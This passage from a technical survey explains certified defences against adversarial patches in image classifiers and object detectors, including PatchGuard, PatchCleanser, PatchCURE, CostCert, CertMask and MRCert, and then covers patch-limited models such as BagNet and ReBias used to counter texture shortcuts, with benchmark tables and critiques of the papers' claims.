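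Levine and Feizi's condition starts from the lead over the whole picture. It has to assume that every position within reach currently favours the correct class and will switch to the rival, a loss of 2 each. The newer condition looks at what those positions actually contributed. In the row of 11 votes, the correct class leads by 4 outside any three neighbours, and 4 is more than 3, so BagCert would certify it too. (Clipped BagNet's condition also counts only the positions out of reach. It requires 2*k* because its values span a range of 2, whereas votes span a range of 1.)

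The step function makes training difficult, because its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the network no direction in which to improve. Metzen and Yatsura keep the step when they compute the votes but use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when they compute the gradients. The training error for a picture is

−min( *L*, *M* ),

where *L* is the correct class's lead over its closest rival divided by the number of positions, and *M* is a target. Training widens the lead until it reaches the target and then stops rewarding further gains. On ImageNet the target was 0.25. By Levine and Feizi's condition, this is enough to withstand an adversarial patch that reaches up to an eighth of the positions. With so many classes, training tended to settle on giving the same votes everywhere, so Metzen and Yatsura added a term that favours a single clear winner.

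With a receptive field of 17 pixels, BagCert certified 22.9% of ImageNet's validation images against 32-by-32-pixel patches. The same network certified 18.9% under Levine and Feizi's condition, so the better proof alone added 4 percentage points. Checking all 50,000 images took about seven minutes.

Metzen and Yatsura also attacked their CIFAR-10 networks. The networks with the highest certified accuracy did not necessarily do best under attack, and those with slightly larger receptive fields did better than their certified accuracy implied. The proof assumes that an attacker who touches the edge of a receptive field controls its vote completely, but the attack usually flipped votes in the middle of the affected block and often failed near its border.

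### Results on ImageNet

The table shows top-1 ImageNet results from 2020 and 2021. Clean accuracy is for defences set up against adversarial patches covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Clean | Certified, 1% of pixels | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust masking, BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| BagCert, 17-pixel field | – | – | 22.9% | – |
| Robust masking, strips | 43.6% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
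| Voting, strips | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

Robust masking with BagNet-17 did best, but against adversarial patches covering 2% of the pixels it certified fewer than half of the pictures it classified correctly. Its top-5 accuracy at that patch size was much higher, at 76.6% clean and 52.9% certified. Metzen and Yatsura reported that BagCert beat all earlier defences, but they compared it with the first version of *PatchGuard*, from May 2020. The 26.0% figure comes from a later version.

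Masking accounts for only part of the lead over the other defences. With ordinary training, masking with BagNet-17 reached 13.3% certified accuracy, compared with 7.1% for clipping but slightly less than strip voting. Applied to the same kind of strip network, masking raised certified accuracy from 14.0% to 15.7%. The extra training added almost 13 points to the BagNet result, more than the change of pooling rule added in either case.

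Researchers have since raised certified accuracy well beyond these figures. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading later defences into those that build on Levine and Feizi's voting and those that mask parts of the input image.

### Why 17 pixels certified the most

A wider receptive field improves clean accuracy but lets the attacker reach more positions. *PatchGuard* measured the balance on ImageNette with all three BagNets and robust masking:

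| Model | Clean (2% setting) | Certified, 1% of pixels | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 96.3% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 82.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 91.8% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% |

BagNet-17 certified the most images at every patch size, though its advantage over BagNet-33 was less than a percentage point. The proof explains this pattern, because in it the correct class loses the evidence from two windows, the attacker's and the mask. When the patch covers 2% of the pixels, these windows can cover 22% of the positions in BagNet-33, 11% in BagNet-17 and 7% in BagNet-9. BagNet-9 loses the least evidence but makes more mistakes even without an attack.

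The best receptive-field width depends on the size of the adversarial patch. On CIFAR-10, *PatchGuard* enlarged the pictures to 192 pixels and tested patches covering up to 6.2% of each picture. Against the largest patch, BagNet-9 certified 37.5% of the pictures, BagNet-17 26.8% and BagNet-33 20.6%, the reverse of their order in clean accuracy. At that patch size, the two windows could cover half of BagNet-33's positions but only 19% of BagNet-9's.

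### Attacks outside the guarantee

A certificate applies only to adversarial patches up to the assumed size. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) criticises the guarantee in *PatchGuard* as brittle, because it gives no protection against a patch even slightly larger than expected. With BagNet-17, a 32-pixel square reaches (32 + 16) / 8 = 6 positions per side, exactly the width of the mask. A 33-pixel square can reach 7, so the mask leaves at least 13 of the attacker's 49 positions uncovered, and the evidence at those positions has no upper limit. Clipping and voting don't fail this suddenly, because each additional position raises the lead required for a certificate by only a fixed amount.

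A defender who chooses a larger mask as a precaution loses little certified accuracy. On ImageNette, a mask designed for squares covering 3% of the pixels certified 85.3% of the pictures against squares covering 2%, compared with 86.7% for a mask designed for 2%. Even for a square of 96 by 96 pixels, which can hide the whole object, *PatchGuard* reports 50.7% certified accuracy. A square of 192 by 192 pixels can affect every position, and the classifier then does no better than chance.

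The patch's shape also matters. Robust masking can handle a rectangular patch if the defender knows its proportions, because the formula for *w* applies separately to width and height. But a mask designed for a square does not cover a long, thin strip of the same area.

Using several adversarial patches also breaks the assumption of a single region. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, studied black and white stickers scattered over road signs, which can make a classifier misclassify one sign as another. A defender could treat the smallest rectangle around all the stickers as a single patch, but it might cover most of the sign. Voting and clipping extend more naturally, because *k* can count every position that any of the stickers can affect. Two well-separated 32-pixel squares would affect 72 positions in BagNet-17, so the correct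 class would need a correspondingly larger lead.

None of these certificates covers slight changes spread over the whole image, which are the more common type of adversarial attack. Such changes reach every position, so a small receptive field provides no protection. When Levine and Feizi tested their defence against such an attack on CIFAR-10, their classifier lost more accuracy than an undefended network, though not dramatically more.

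### Hiding an object from a detector

An object detector has a harder task than a classifier because it must draw a box around every object in a picture and name each one. An attacker can use an adversarial patch to make it miss an object, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adapted the methods above to defend against this *hiding attack*.

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary object detector alongside a BagNet-33. It sets negative values in the BagNet's evidence to zero, then slides a window over the result to estimate at each location whether any object is present. It compares the resulting map with the detector's boxes and raises an alert if the map shows a cluster of high values where the detector has drawn no box. If the detector finds an object that the map misses, the system keeps the detector's result, so the BagNet's lower accuracy rarely affects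 ordinary use.

To hide an object without an alert, an attacker has to fool both the ordinary detector and the map, so the proof only has to cover the map. The attacker can lower the map most by setting all the evidence the adversarial patch can affect to zero. If a cluster still remains inside the object's true box for every allowed patch location, the system will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert. The evidence needs no upper limit here, because raising it can only make an alert more likely.

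On three standard data sets, the defence lowered average precision, the usual measure of detection quality, by less than one point. The guarantee covered far fewer objects than one might expect from the classification results. The table shows the share of objects with a certificate, with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector and an adversarial patch 32 pixels wide. Images were 416 by 416 pixels for the first two data sets and 224 by 740 for KITTI, a set of street scenes.

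| Location of the adversarial patch | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 24.6% | 10.1% | 30.6% |
| Close to the object | 18.6% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| On the object | 7.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

Small objects cause much of the difficulty. In MS COCO, more than 44% of the objects are smaller than the adversarial patch, so the patch can cover them completely. The guarantee also assumes a single patch and doesn't stop an attacker from making the detector report objects that aren't there. An alert is also weaker than a correct detection. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could respond to an alert by handing control back to the driver, so an attacker who cannot hide a pedestrian may still be able to interrupt automated driving.

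## Choosing between small and large receptive fields in a defence

Small receptive fields make robust masking much less accurate. With BagNet-17, it classified only 54.6% of unattacked ImageNet pictures correctly. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore masks the picture itself instead of the evidence map.

PatchCleanser makes many copies of an image, masks a different square in each, and runs an ordinary network with a large receptive field on every copy. If a mask covers the whole adversarial patch, the network's prediction for that copy can't depend on the attacker's pixels. The defender doesn't know which copy this is, so PatchCleanser compares the predictions to find a reliable one.

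### Placing the masks

Trying every location would take too long, because a mask 24 pixels wide fits into a 224-pixel picture in about 40,000 places. PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks. Let *W* be the width of the picture, *p* the width of the adversarial patch and *n* the number of masks along each side. The distance *d* between neighbouring masks and the mask width *m* are then

*d* = ⌈(*W* − *p* + 1) / *n*⌉

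*m* = *p* + *d* − 1.

For a 32-pixel adversarial patch and six masks per side, the stride *d* is 33 pixels and the mask width *m* is 64. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63, and the second starts at pixel 33. An adversarial patch that extends past the first mask must start at pixel 33 or later, so any patch that starts within the first mask is fully covered by one of the two.

Using six masks per side gives 36 masks in two dimensions, each hiding 8% of the picture. Using three per side gives only nine, but each hides 18%. Fewer masks save time but make the masked copies harder to classify.

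### Why agreement certifies the answer

PatchCleanser's *double masking* has three steps:

1. Classify the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the most common one. Keep its mask in place, add every mask in turn as a second one, and classify again. If all the new answers agree, return that answer.
3. If step 2 returns nothing, return the most common answer from step 1.

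Suppose an attacked picture of a dog gets the answer "cat" with 34 masks, "fox" with one and "dog" with one. The "dog" mask covers the adversarial patch, so the answer stays "dog" when a second mask is added. The "fox" mask leaves part of the patch visible. When a second mask covers that part, the answer changes to "dog", so step 2 rejects "fox".

The guarantee requires the network to classify the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may consist of the same mask twice, so this includes every single mask. No adversarial patch of the assumed size can then produce a wrong result:

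- **Step 1 can't return a wrong answer.** At least one mask covers the adversarial patch and gives the correct answer, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one.
- **Step 2 can't return a wrong answer.** Whatever the first mask hides, some second mask covers the adversarial patch and gives the correct answer, which prevents agreement on a wrong one.
- **Step 3 can't return a wrong answer.** If the most common answer is wrong, the correct one is among those that step 2 examines. With the adversarial patch already covered, every second mask also gives the correct answer, so step 2 has returned it.

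A program certifies a picture by checking the condition on the clean version. With 36 masks, it must classify 666 different copies, 36 with one mask and 630 with two.

### Accuracy gained and time lost

PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial patches covering 2% of the pixels, using a network that was also trained on a larger image dataset. In their later PatchCURE study, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet. The defended network reached 82.5% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy, compared with 83.7% clean accuracy without the defence.

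This is more than twice the 26.0% that robust masking achieves with BagNet-17, even though two of PatchCleanser's masks can hide 16% of a picture and the two windows in robust masking only 11%. BagNet-17, the network with small receptive fields, is much less accurate on what remains visible.

The defence in *PatchCleanser* slowed the network from 192 pictures per second to 2. With fewer masks, it processed 12.5 pictures per second, 15 times slower than no defence, and certified 55.1% of pictures. These speeds are for unattacked pictures, most of which need only the first step. An attacker who makes the first step's predictions disagree can trigger the second step, which in the worst case raises the number of classifications from 36 to roughly 36², or 1,296. The paper also describes a variant whose worst case grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but its clean accuracy is lower.

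Training can raise certified accuracy without slowing the defence. PatchCleanser trains its networks on pictures with two randomly placed masks. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) noticed that the networks still failed on some masked copies in which enough of the object was visible to recognise it. They searched for the mask that increased the training error most, then for the second mask that increased it most, and trained on the result. The search takes 26 classifications per training picture, while trying every pair would take 666.

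With 36 masks, this raised a ViT's certified accuracy against adversarial patches covering 3% of the pixels from 58.1% to 62.3%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%. With nine masks, certified accuracy against the same patches rose from 52.5% to 57.7%.

### PatchCURE's split network

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the entire network again for every mask. PatchCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, repeats only part of that work. It splits the network at a chosen layer. The layers before the split have small receptive fields and process the whole picture once. PatchCURE then applies double masking to the resulting grid of features, so only the layers after the split run again for each mask.

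With small receptive fields, an attacker can affect few enough feature-map positions for a mask to cover them all. The earlier formula gives the size of that mask.

The split point determines how much of the network PatchCURE has to repeat. If it comes before the first layer, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser. If it comes after the last one, PatchCURE repeats only the averaging and the linear classifier. These take about 1/500 as much computation as the rest of the network, so repeating them dozens of times adds little time.

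The next table gives ImageNet results for this fast setting against an attacker's 32-pixel square covering 2% of the picture. The transformers confine attention to squares or strips, as described earlier. The second column gives the largest share of the features that the attacker can affect, calculated from the formula and assuming the usual 8-pixel spacing for BagNet-45.

| Receptive field | Within reach | Clean | Certified | Pictures per second |
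|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 32 × 32 | 8% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158 |
| Transformer, 224 × 16 | 21% | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |
| Transformer, 224 × 32 | 29% | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
| BagNet-17 | 5% | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115 |
| BagNet-33 | 11% | 70.8% | 42.2% | 137 |
| BagNet-45 | 19% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 133 |

Among the BagNets, a wider receptive field raises clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy, the same trade-off as in earlier defences. The transformers with strips do surprisingly well given how much of the picture the attacker can affect. Two separate masks on the 224 by 32 strips hide at least four of the seven strips, or 57% of the picture, and the network still classifies 44.2% of the pictures correctly under every pair of masks.

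### Which design to choose

If the defence has to run at nearly the speed of an undefended network, the transformer with 224 by 16 strips is the best general choice in the table. It has the highest certified accuracy, and only the version with wider strips beats it on clean accuracy and speed. A user who expects few attacks might prefer the wider strips, but they are the most sensitive to adversarial patches larger than expected. The 32 by 32 squares work better against such patches.

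The 224 by 16 transformer beats all three BagNets on clean accuracy, certified accuracy and speed. Field size alone doesn't explain this. BagNet-33 and the transformer with 32 by 32 squares have fields of nearly the same size and are about equally accurate without a defence, but the transformer's certified accuracy is 4.6 points higher. Its squares don't overlap, so the attacker reaches a smaller share of them.

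Differences in training may also have favoured the transformers. Xiang and colleagues trained the BagNets from scratch but started the transformers from weights trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, which is useful preparation for masking.

BagNet-17's certified accuracy still rose from 26.0% with robust masking to 44.1% with the new method. Part of the gain came from the newer training recipe. But better accuracy on clean pictures can't account for all of it, because the share of correctly classified pictures that the defence could certify also rose, from 48% to 67%.

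A user with more computing time can move the split towards the start of the network. The next table shows this for the transformer with 224 by 32 strips, which has 12 attention layers, and includes PatchCleanser for comparison.

| Layers with small fields | Clean | Certified | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58 |
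| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34 |
| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 24 |
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 20 |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, more masks | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

Reducing the number of small-field layers from 12 to zero makes the defence almost ten times slower but raises certified accuracy by only 3.6 points, probably because the masks still cover whole strips. Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes by the halfway point, so there is little reason to reduce the number further. PatchCleanser with fewer masks runs at 12.5 pictures per second, and its certified accuracy is 7 points higher than that of the slowest strip version. Combining square masks with a split in the middle of the network might do better, but the published table doesn't include that combination.

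Xiang and colleagues measured these speeds on one workstation graphics card. The ranking could differ on the small processors in cars or cameras, where memory also matters.

### Better guarantees from votes on strips

Defences that rely on voting also still use small visible regions. Smoothed ViT, from 2021, kept Levine and Feizi's method of classifying narrow strips but replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at 2% rose from 14.0% to 38.2%, and clean accuracy from 44.4% to 73.2%. The strips cover about the same share of the picture in both, so the gain came mostly from the network and its training. However, Smoothed ViT's most robust version processes only 0.8 pictures per second on the hardware above. Double masking with BagNet-17 certifies more pictures and runs over 100 times faster, but its clean accuracy is lower.

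CostCert, introduced in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), applies a better proof to such votes. It is designed to guarantee that the correct class stays among a classifier's first few guesses, which matters for a shopping app that shows several matches for a photograph. PatchCleanser can't give this guarantee because its proof requires all the masked copies to agree on one class.

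Earlier voting proofs compare the correct class with each rival separately, each time assuming that the rival gets every vote the attacker can change. Zhou and colleagues give an example with 17 votes, in which "panda" has nine and "dog" and "cat" have four each. The adversarial patch can change three of the panda votes, which would leave panda with six. Either rival could then reach seven, so the older proofs guarantee only that panda stays in the top three. But raising both rivals to a tie with panda would take four votes, two for each, and the attacker controls only three, so panda must stay in the top two.

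CostCert calculates this minimum cost for every location of the adversarial patch:

cost = sum, over the rivals that are cheapest to raise, of (untouched votes for the correct class − untouched votes for the rival).

The sum includes just enough rival classes to push the correct class out of the top *k*. If the attack always needs more votes than the patch can change, the picture is certified. The table compares three rules on ImageNet pictures with adversarial patches covering 2% of the pixels. All three use the same network, a ViT-B/16 that classifies strips 19 pixels wide.

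| Rule | Top-1 clean | Top-1 certified | Top-5 clean | Top-5 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate comparisons | 70.3% | 41.0% | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Robust masking | 68.9% | 43.5% | 85.1% | 62.2% |
| CostCert | 70.3% | 41.0% | 87.7% | 66.4% |

CostCert adds nothing for a single guess, where robust masking certifies more. Its advantage grows with the number of guesses and the size of the adversarial patch. A square patch 96 pixels wide touches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of the 224 strips, which leaves the correct class with at most 110 untouched votes. If each rival is compared with the correct class separately, every rival could overtake it, so certified accuracy is zero. But the attacker controls only 114 votes and would need up to 550 to raise five rivals to 110 each. Across three data sets, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images at this patch size, for the top five or top ten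 guesses.

The base network is an ordinary transformer, but CostCert still relies on small visible regions, because each vote depends on a single strip.

### CertMask and the cost of one round

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both small receptive fields and PatchCleanser's second round of masking. CertMask places masks so that several, normally six, cover each possible location of the adversarial patch. If the predictions on the masked copies differ and one class appears exactly six times, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common prediction. With a ViT, they report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet at 2%, which would be 13 points better than PatchCleanser.

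CertMask's certified figure is not as well supported as PatchCleanser's. *CertMask* proves that enough masks cover the adversarial patch, but not that the voting rule then picks the correct label. If the model correctly labels six copies of an image "dog" when the patch is covered, an attacker who can influence the other copies could make the model label one of them "dog" and the rest "cat". "Dog" then appears seven times instead of six, and the rule returns "cat".

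If a model classifies an image correctly under every single mask, the defence can detect an attack, because the copy with the attack covered will disagree with a wrong answer. But that isn't enough to recover the correct class by this rule. In the PatchCURE study, a detection-only defence with a ViT reached 74.3%, close to CertMask's 75.5%, so CertMask's figure may measure something nearer to detection than to recovery.

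CertMask's speed advantage is also uncertain. The number of classifications grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than to the square of that number, but CertMask needs many more masks. Its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies of each picture in the setting for 2%, while PatchCleanser usually needs 36 for an unattacked picture. Lyu and colleagues report no measured speeds.

### Certificates for pictures that may already be attacked

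The certificates so far require a clean, labelled test picture. Users can estimate from them how often a defence will work, but can't tell whether to trust its answer for a new picture, which an attacker may already have altered. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that can certify its answer for such a picture.

PatchCleanser's condition for certifying a picture doesn't work when the true label is unknown. A program would have to compare the classifier's answers for masked copies with its answer for the unmasked picture. If an adversarial patch has changed the unmasked answer, the mask that covers the patch restores the original answer. The answers then disagree, so the attacked picture can never get a certificate.

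MRCert's certificate says that the defence would return the same answer for every picture that differs from the input in one region of the assumed size. If the input has been attacked once, the original is one of those pictures, so the answer must match the original's. (That answer may still be wrong, if the defence misclassifies the original.) The proof also has to cover an attacked input with a second altered region, which takes more masks:

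- If no pair of masks changes the answer, MRCert treats the input as unattacked. It issues a certificate if no set of three masks changes the answer either.
- If some pair does change the answer, MRCert looks for a first mask that gives a stable answer. It issues a certificate if adding any three further masks leaves that answer unchanged.

If a network classifies a clean picture correctly under every set of four masks, MRCert is guaranteed to certify both that picture and any version of it with one adversarial patch. Zhou and colleagues call this *round-trip* certification. The table compares it with ordinary certification on clean ImageNet pictures. All three defences use PatchCURE's transformer as their base.

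| Defence | Clean, 32 pixels | Certified, 16 pixels | Round-trip, 16 pixels | Certified, 32 pixels | Round-trip, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 63.5% | impossible | 53.4% | impossible |
| Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert has the same clean accuracy as PatchCURE and almost 14 points less ordinary certified accuracy at 32 pixels, but it can certify some attacked pictures. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 pictures with 16-pixel adversarial patches. Among those that the undefended network then misclassified, MRCert gave correct, certified answers for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none.

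Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. This speed is similar to that of other recent defences but too slow for a car that has to react to a road sign.

MRCert's base network still uses small receptive fields, but in a transformer instead of a BagNet. Round-trip certification requires the same condition as protection against two adversarial patches. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE's BagNet version can't certify any picture against two patches, whatever their size.

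## Using patch-limited models against local shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training pictures but stops working when conditions change. Brendel and Bethge argued that a network trained on photographs learns local cues and "will inevitably fail" on cartoon-like pictures that lack them. Researchers have since tested BagNets and ordinary networks on stylised, sketched and corrupted pictures. Some have trained ordinary networks against a patch-limited model to push them towards cues that small patches do not contain.

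### Replacing the texture of every picture

Geirhos and colleagues ran the most direct test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The resulting images, called Stylized-ImageNet, mostly keep their large shapes, but their textures no longer indicate the class. The table gives top-5 accuracy, where random guessing would score 0.5%.

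| Network | Photos → photos | Photos → stylised | Stylised → stylised | Stylised → photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |

(The arrows run from the training pictures to the test pictures.)

The prediction holds for the BagNets, which fall almost to chance when the style changes. It also largely holds for ResNet-50, which keeps 18% of its accuracy, compared with 5% for BagNet-33.

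Networks often fail on any pictures unlike their training data, so these drops alone don't prove that the missing textures were the cause. The last column shows that ResNet-50 reached 82.6% on photographs after training only on stylised pictures, so the same architecture can learn features that work on both. The BagNets did much worse on this test.

BagNet-33 reached 48.9% when trained on stylised pictures, almost a hundred times chance and more than half of ResNet-50's 79.0%, without using any global structure. The pictures therefore still contain a lot of local evidence, probably in the form of small shapes. Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to combine information over long distances is too strong.

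### Sketches, silhouettes and damaged pictures

BagNets are less accurate than ResNet-50, so a fairer test compares them with networks that do equally well on photographs. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) provide the data for this in *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (not the 2020 paper on error consistency), which measured 326 models. They divided each model's accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on ordinary ones. The corruption score uses ImageNet-C, which adds damage such as noise, blur and JPEG compression. The domain score is the geometric mean of five such ratios, one each for artistic renditions, sketches, stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes.

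| Network | Top-1 on photos | Corruption score | Domain score | Shape preference | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 46% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4% | 16 |
| BagNet-17 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 3% | 16 |
| SqueezeNet | 58% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 21% | 1 |
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 26% | 61 |
| BagNet-33 | 65% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 5% | 18 |
| VGG-16 | 72% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 11% | 138 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 0.64 | 1.12 | 58% | 151 |

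BagNet-17, SqueezeNet and AlexNet are almost equally accurate on photographs, but BagNet-17 does clearly worse on corrupted pictures and only about half as well when the domain changes. Low capacity can't be the reason, because SqueezeNet does better with a sixteenth as many weights as BagNet-17. This is good evidence that restricting a model to small patches makes it fragile in the way Brendel and Bethge expected. VGG-16, which most resembled a BagNet in their tests, also does worse than AlexNet when the domain changes, although it is more accurate on photographs.

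CLIP does not fail on such pictures. (Its score can exceed 1, probably because the edge drawings and silhouettes only have to be sorted into 16 broad categories.) But CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, which include many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) shows examples in LAION, a similar web collection. So CLIP's success doesn't contradict a prediction about networks trained on photographs.

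BagNet-33 is also sensitive to noise over an unusually wide range of scales, from fine grain to broad blotches. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) fitted a curve to the scales at which noise disrupts recognition. The curve's width was 0.42 for people, 1.69 for ResNet-50 and 3.28 for BagNet-33, although the last estimate has a standard error of 1.02.

### Do ResNet-50 and BagNet-9 fail on the same pictures?

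Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The main comparison left out BagNets, but a separate one measured the error consistency κ between ResNet-50 and several other networks, including BagNet-9.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
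|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

ResNet-50's errors resemble those of a vision transformer more than those of BagNet-9, although BagNet-9 is a modified ResNet-50. The researchers had expected this because they thought flexible networks learn the same shortcuts from the same data, while a 9-pixel receptive field prevents BagNet-9 from learning some of them.

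However, a difference in accuracy also lowers κ. If one network is right on 60% of the pictures and another on 20%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the stronger network is right on every picture the weaker one gets right. BagNet-9 is much less accurate than ResNet-50, which could explain part of the gap. BagNet-33 would have made a better comparison.

The same study gives reason to doubt the word "inevitably" in the prediction. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 sets, and the largest improvement came from training on more images, with training sets of 14 million to about a billion.

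### Training a network to be independent of a BagNet

In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) used a patch-limited model as an opponent during training rather than collecting more pictures. Their method, ReBias, trains an ordinary network *f* alongside a BagNet-like network *g* and penalises *f* if its features depend statistically on those of *g*. They chose this approach because a model that can use only local cues is easy to build, whereas photographs of frogs away from swamps are expensive to collect and nobody can list every texture that might act as a shortcut.

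The measure of dependence is the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC, which compares how two networks group the same pictures. For a batch of *m* pictures, let *A*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between *f*'s features for pictures *i* and *j*, on a scale where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean very different. Let *B*ᵢⱼ be the same for *g*. After shifting both tables so that every row and column averages zero, a simple estimate is

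HSIC = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ / (*m* − 1)².

Suppose a batch contains a frog in a swamp, a bird in a swamp, a frog on grass and a bird on grass, and *g* groups them by background. If *f* does the same, HSIC is 4/9, or 0.44. If *f* groups them by animal, the positive and negative products cancel and HSIC is 0. With enough data and the kind of similarity that ReBias uses, HSIC is zero only if the two sets of features are independent. (ReBias itself uses a variant of the formula that corrects for small batches.)

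Write *E* for a network's classification error. The full objective is

min over *f* of { *E*(*f*) + λ · max over *g* of [ HSIC(*f*, *g*) − λ_g *E*(*g*) ] }.

Training alternates between the two networks, improving each one's classification. It also pushes *g* to match *f*'s groupings as closely as local features allow, and *f* to reduce that match. The easiest way for *f* to reduce the match without losing accuracy is to group pictures by something that *g* cannot detect.

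The two parts of *f*'s objective conflict to some extent. If *f* classified every picture correctly and *g* did better than chance, their features could not be independent, because both would contain information about the label. Bahng and colleagues therefore penalize dependence without requiring full independence, so *f* can keep some of the cues *g* uses.

### What ReBias gained

Bahng and colleagues tested ReBias on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes. They trained the main network, a ResNet-18 with a receptive field 435 pixels wide, against a BagNet-18, whose receptive field is 43 pixels wide. The table shows averages over three training runs. For the texture-balanced column, they clustered the pictures by texture and averaged accuracy over combinations of cluster and class, so that unusual combinations count as much as common ones. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50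 misclassified, often because of misleading backgrounds.

| Training | Ordinary test | Texture-balanced | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 90.8% | 88.8% | 24.9% | 54.2% |
| BagNet-18, ordinary | 67.7% | 65.9% | 18.8% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-18, stylised pictures | 88.4% | 86.6% | 24.6% | 61.1% |
| ResNet-18, RUBi | 90.5% | 88.6% | 27.7% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-18, LearnedMixin | 64.1% | 62.7% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
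| ResNet-18, ReBias | 91.9% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 57.5% |

ReBias improved all four results, including accuracy on ordinary pictures. The choice of penalty mattered. RUBi and LearnedMixin also use a biased model's predictions, but they adjust the main network's logits instead of measuring dependence. RUBi improved only the ImageNet-A result, and LearnedMixin lowered all four.

The texture-balanced column is weak evidence of how far ReBias reduced reliance on texture, because the test barely separates BagNet-18, which can use only local features, from ResNet-18. BagNet-18 lost 1.8 points between the ordinary and the balanced test, and ResNet-18 lost 2.0. The 4.7-point gain on ImageNet-A is more convincing, though still indirect.

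Bahng and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on handwritten digits, in which most examples of each digit had the same background colour. The opponent in ReBias used only 1 by 1 convolutions, which suits a cue that is visible in a single pixel. When 99.7% of the training digits had their usual colour, ReBias raised accuracy on randomly coloured test digits from 33.4% to 64.2%. With slightly more counterexamples, when 99% had their usual colour, ReBias no longer helped, scoring 88.1% compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

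The same idea works for other restrictions. To recognise actions in video, ReBias trained a model against a network that could not combine frames over time. This raised accuracy from 18.9% to 22.4% on videos of a mime artist, which lack the usual scenery and objects.

### Penalising predictive patches

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduces *patch-wise adversarial regularisation* (PAR), which trains a network against a small side classifier attached to one of its own early layers. At each position, the side classifier predicts the image's class from the features at that position alone.

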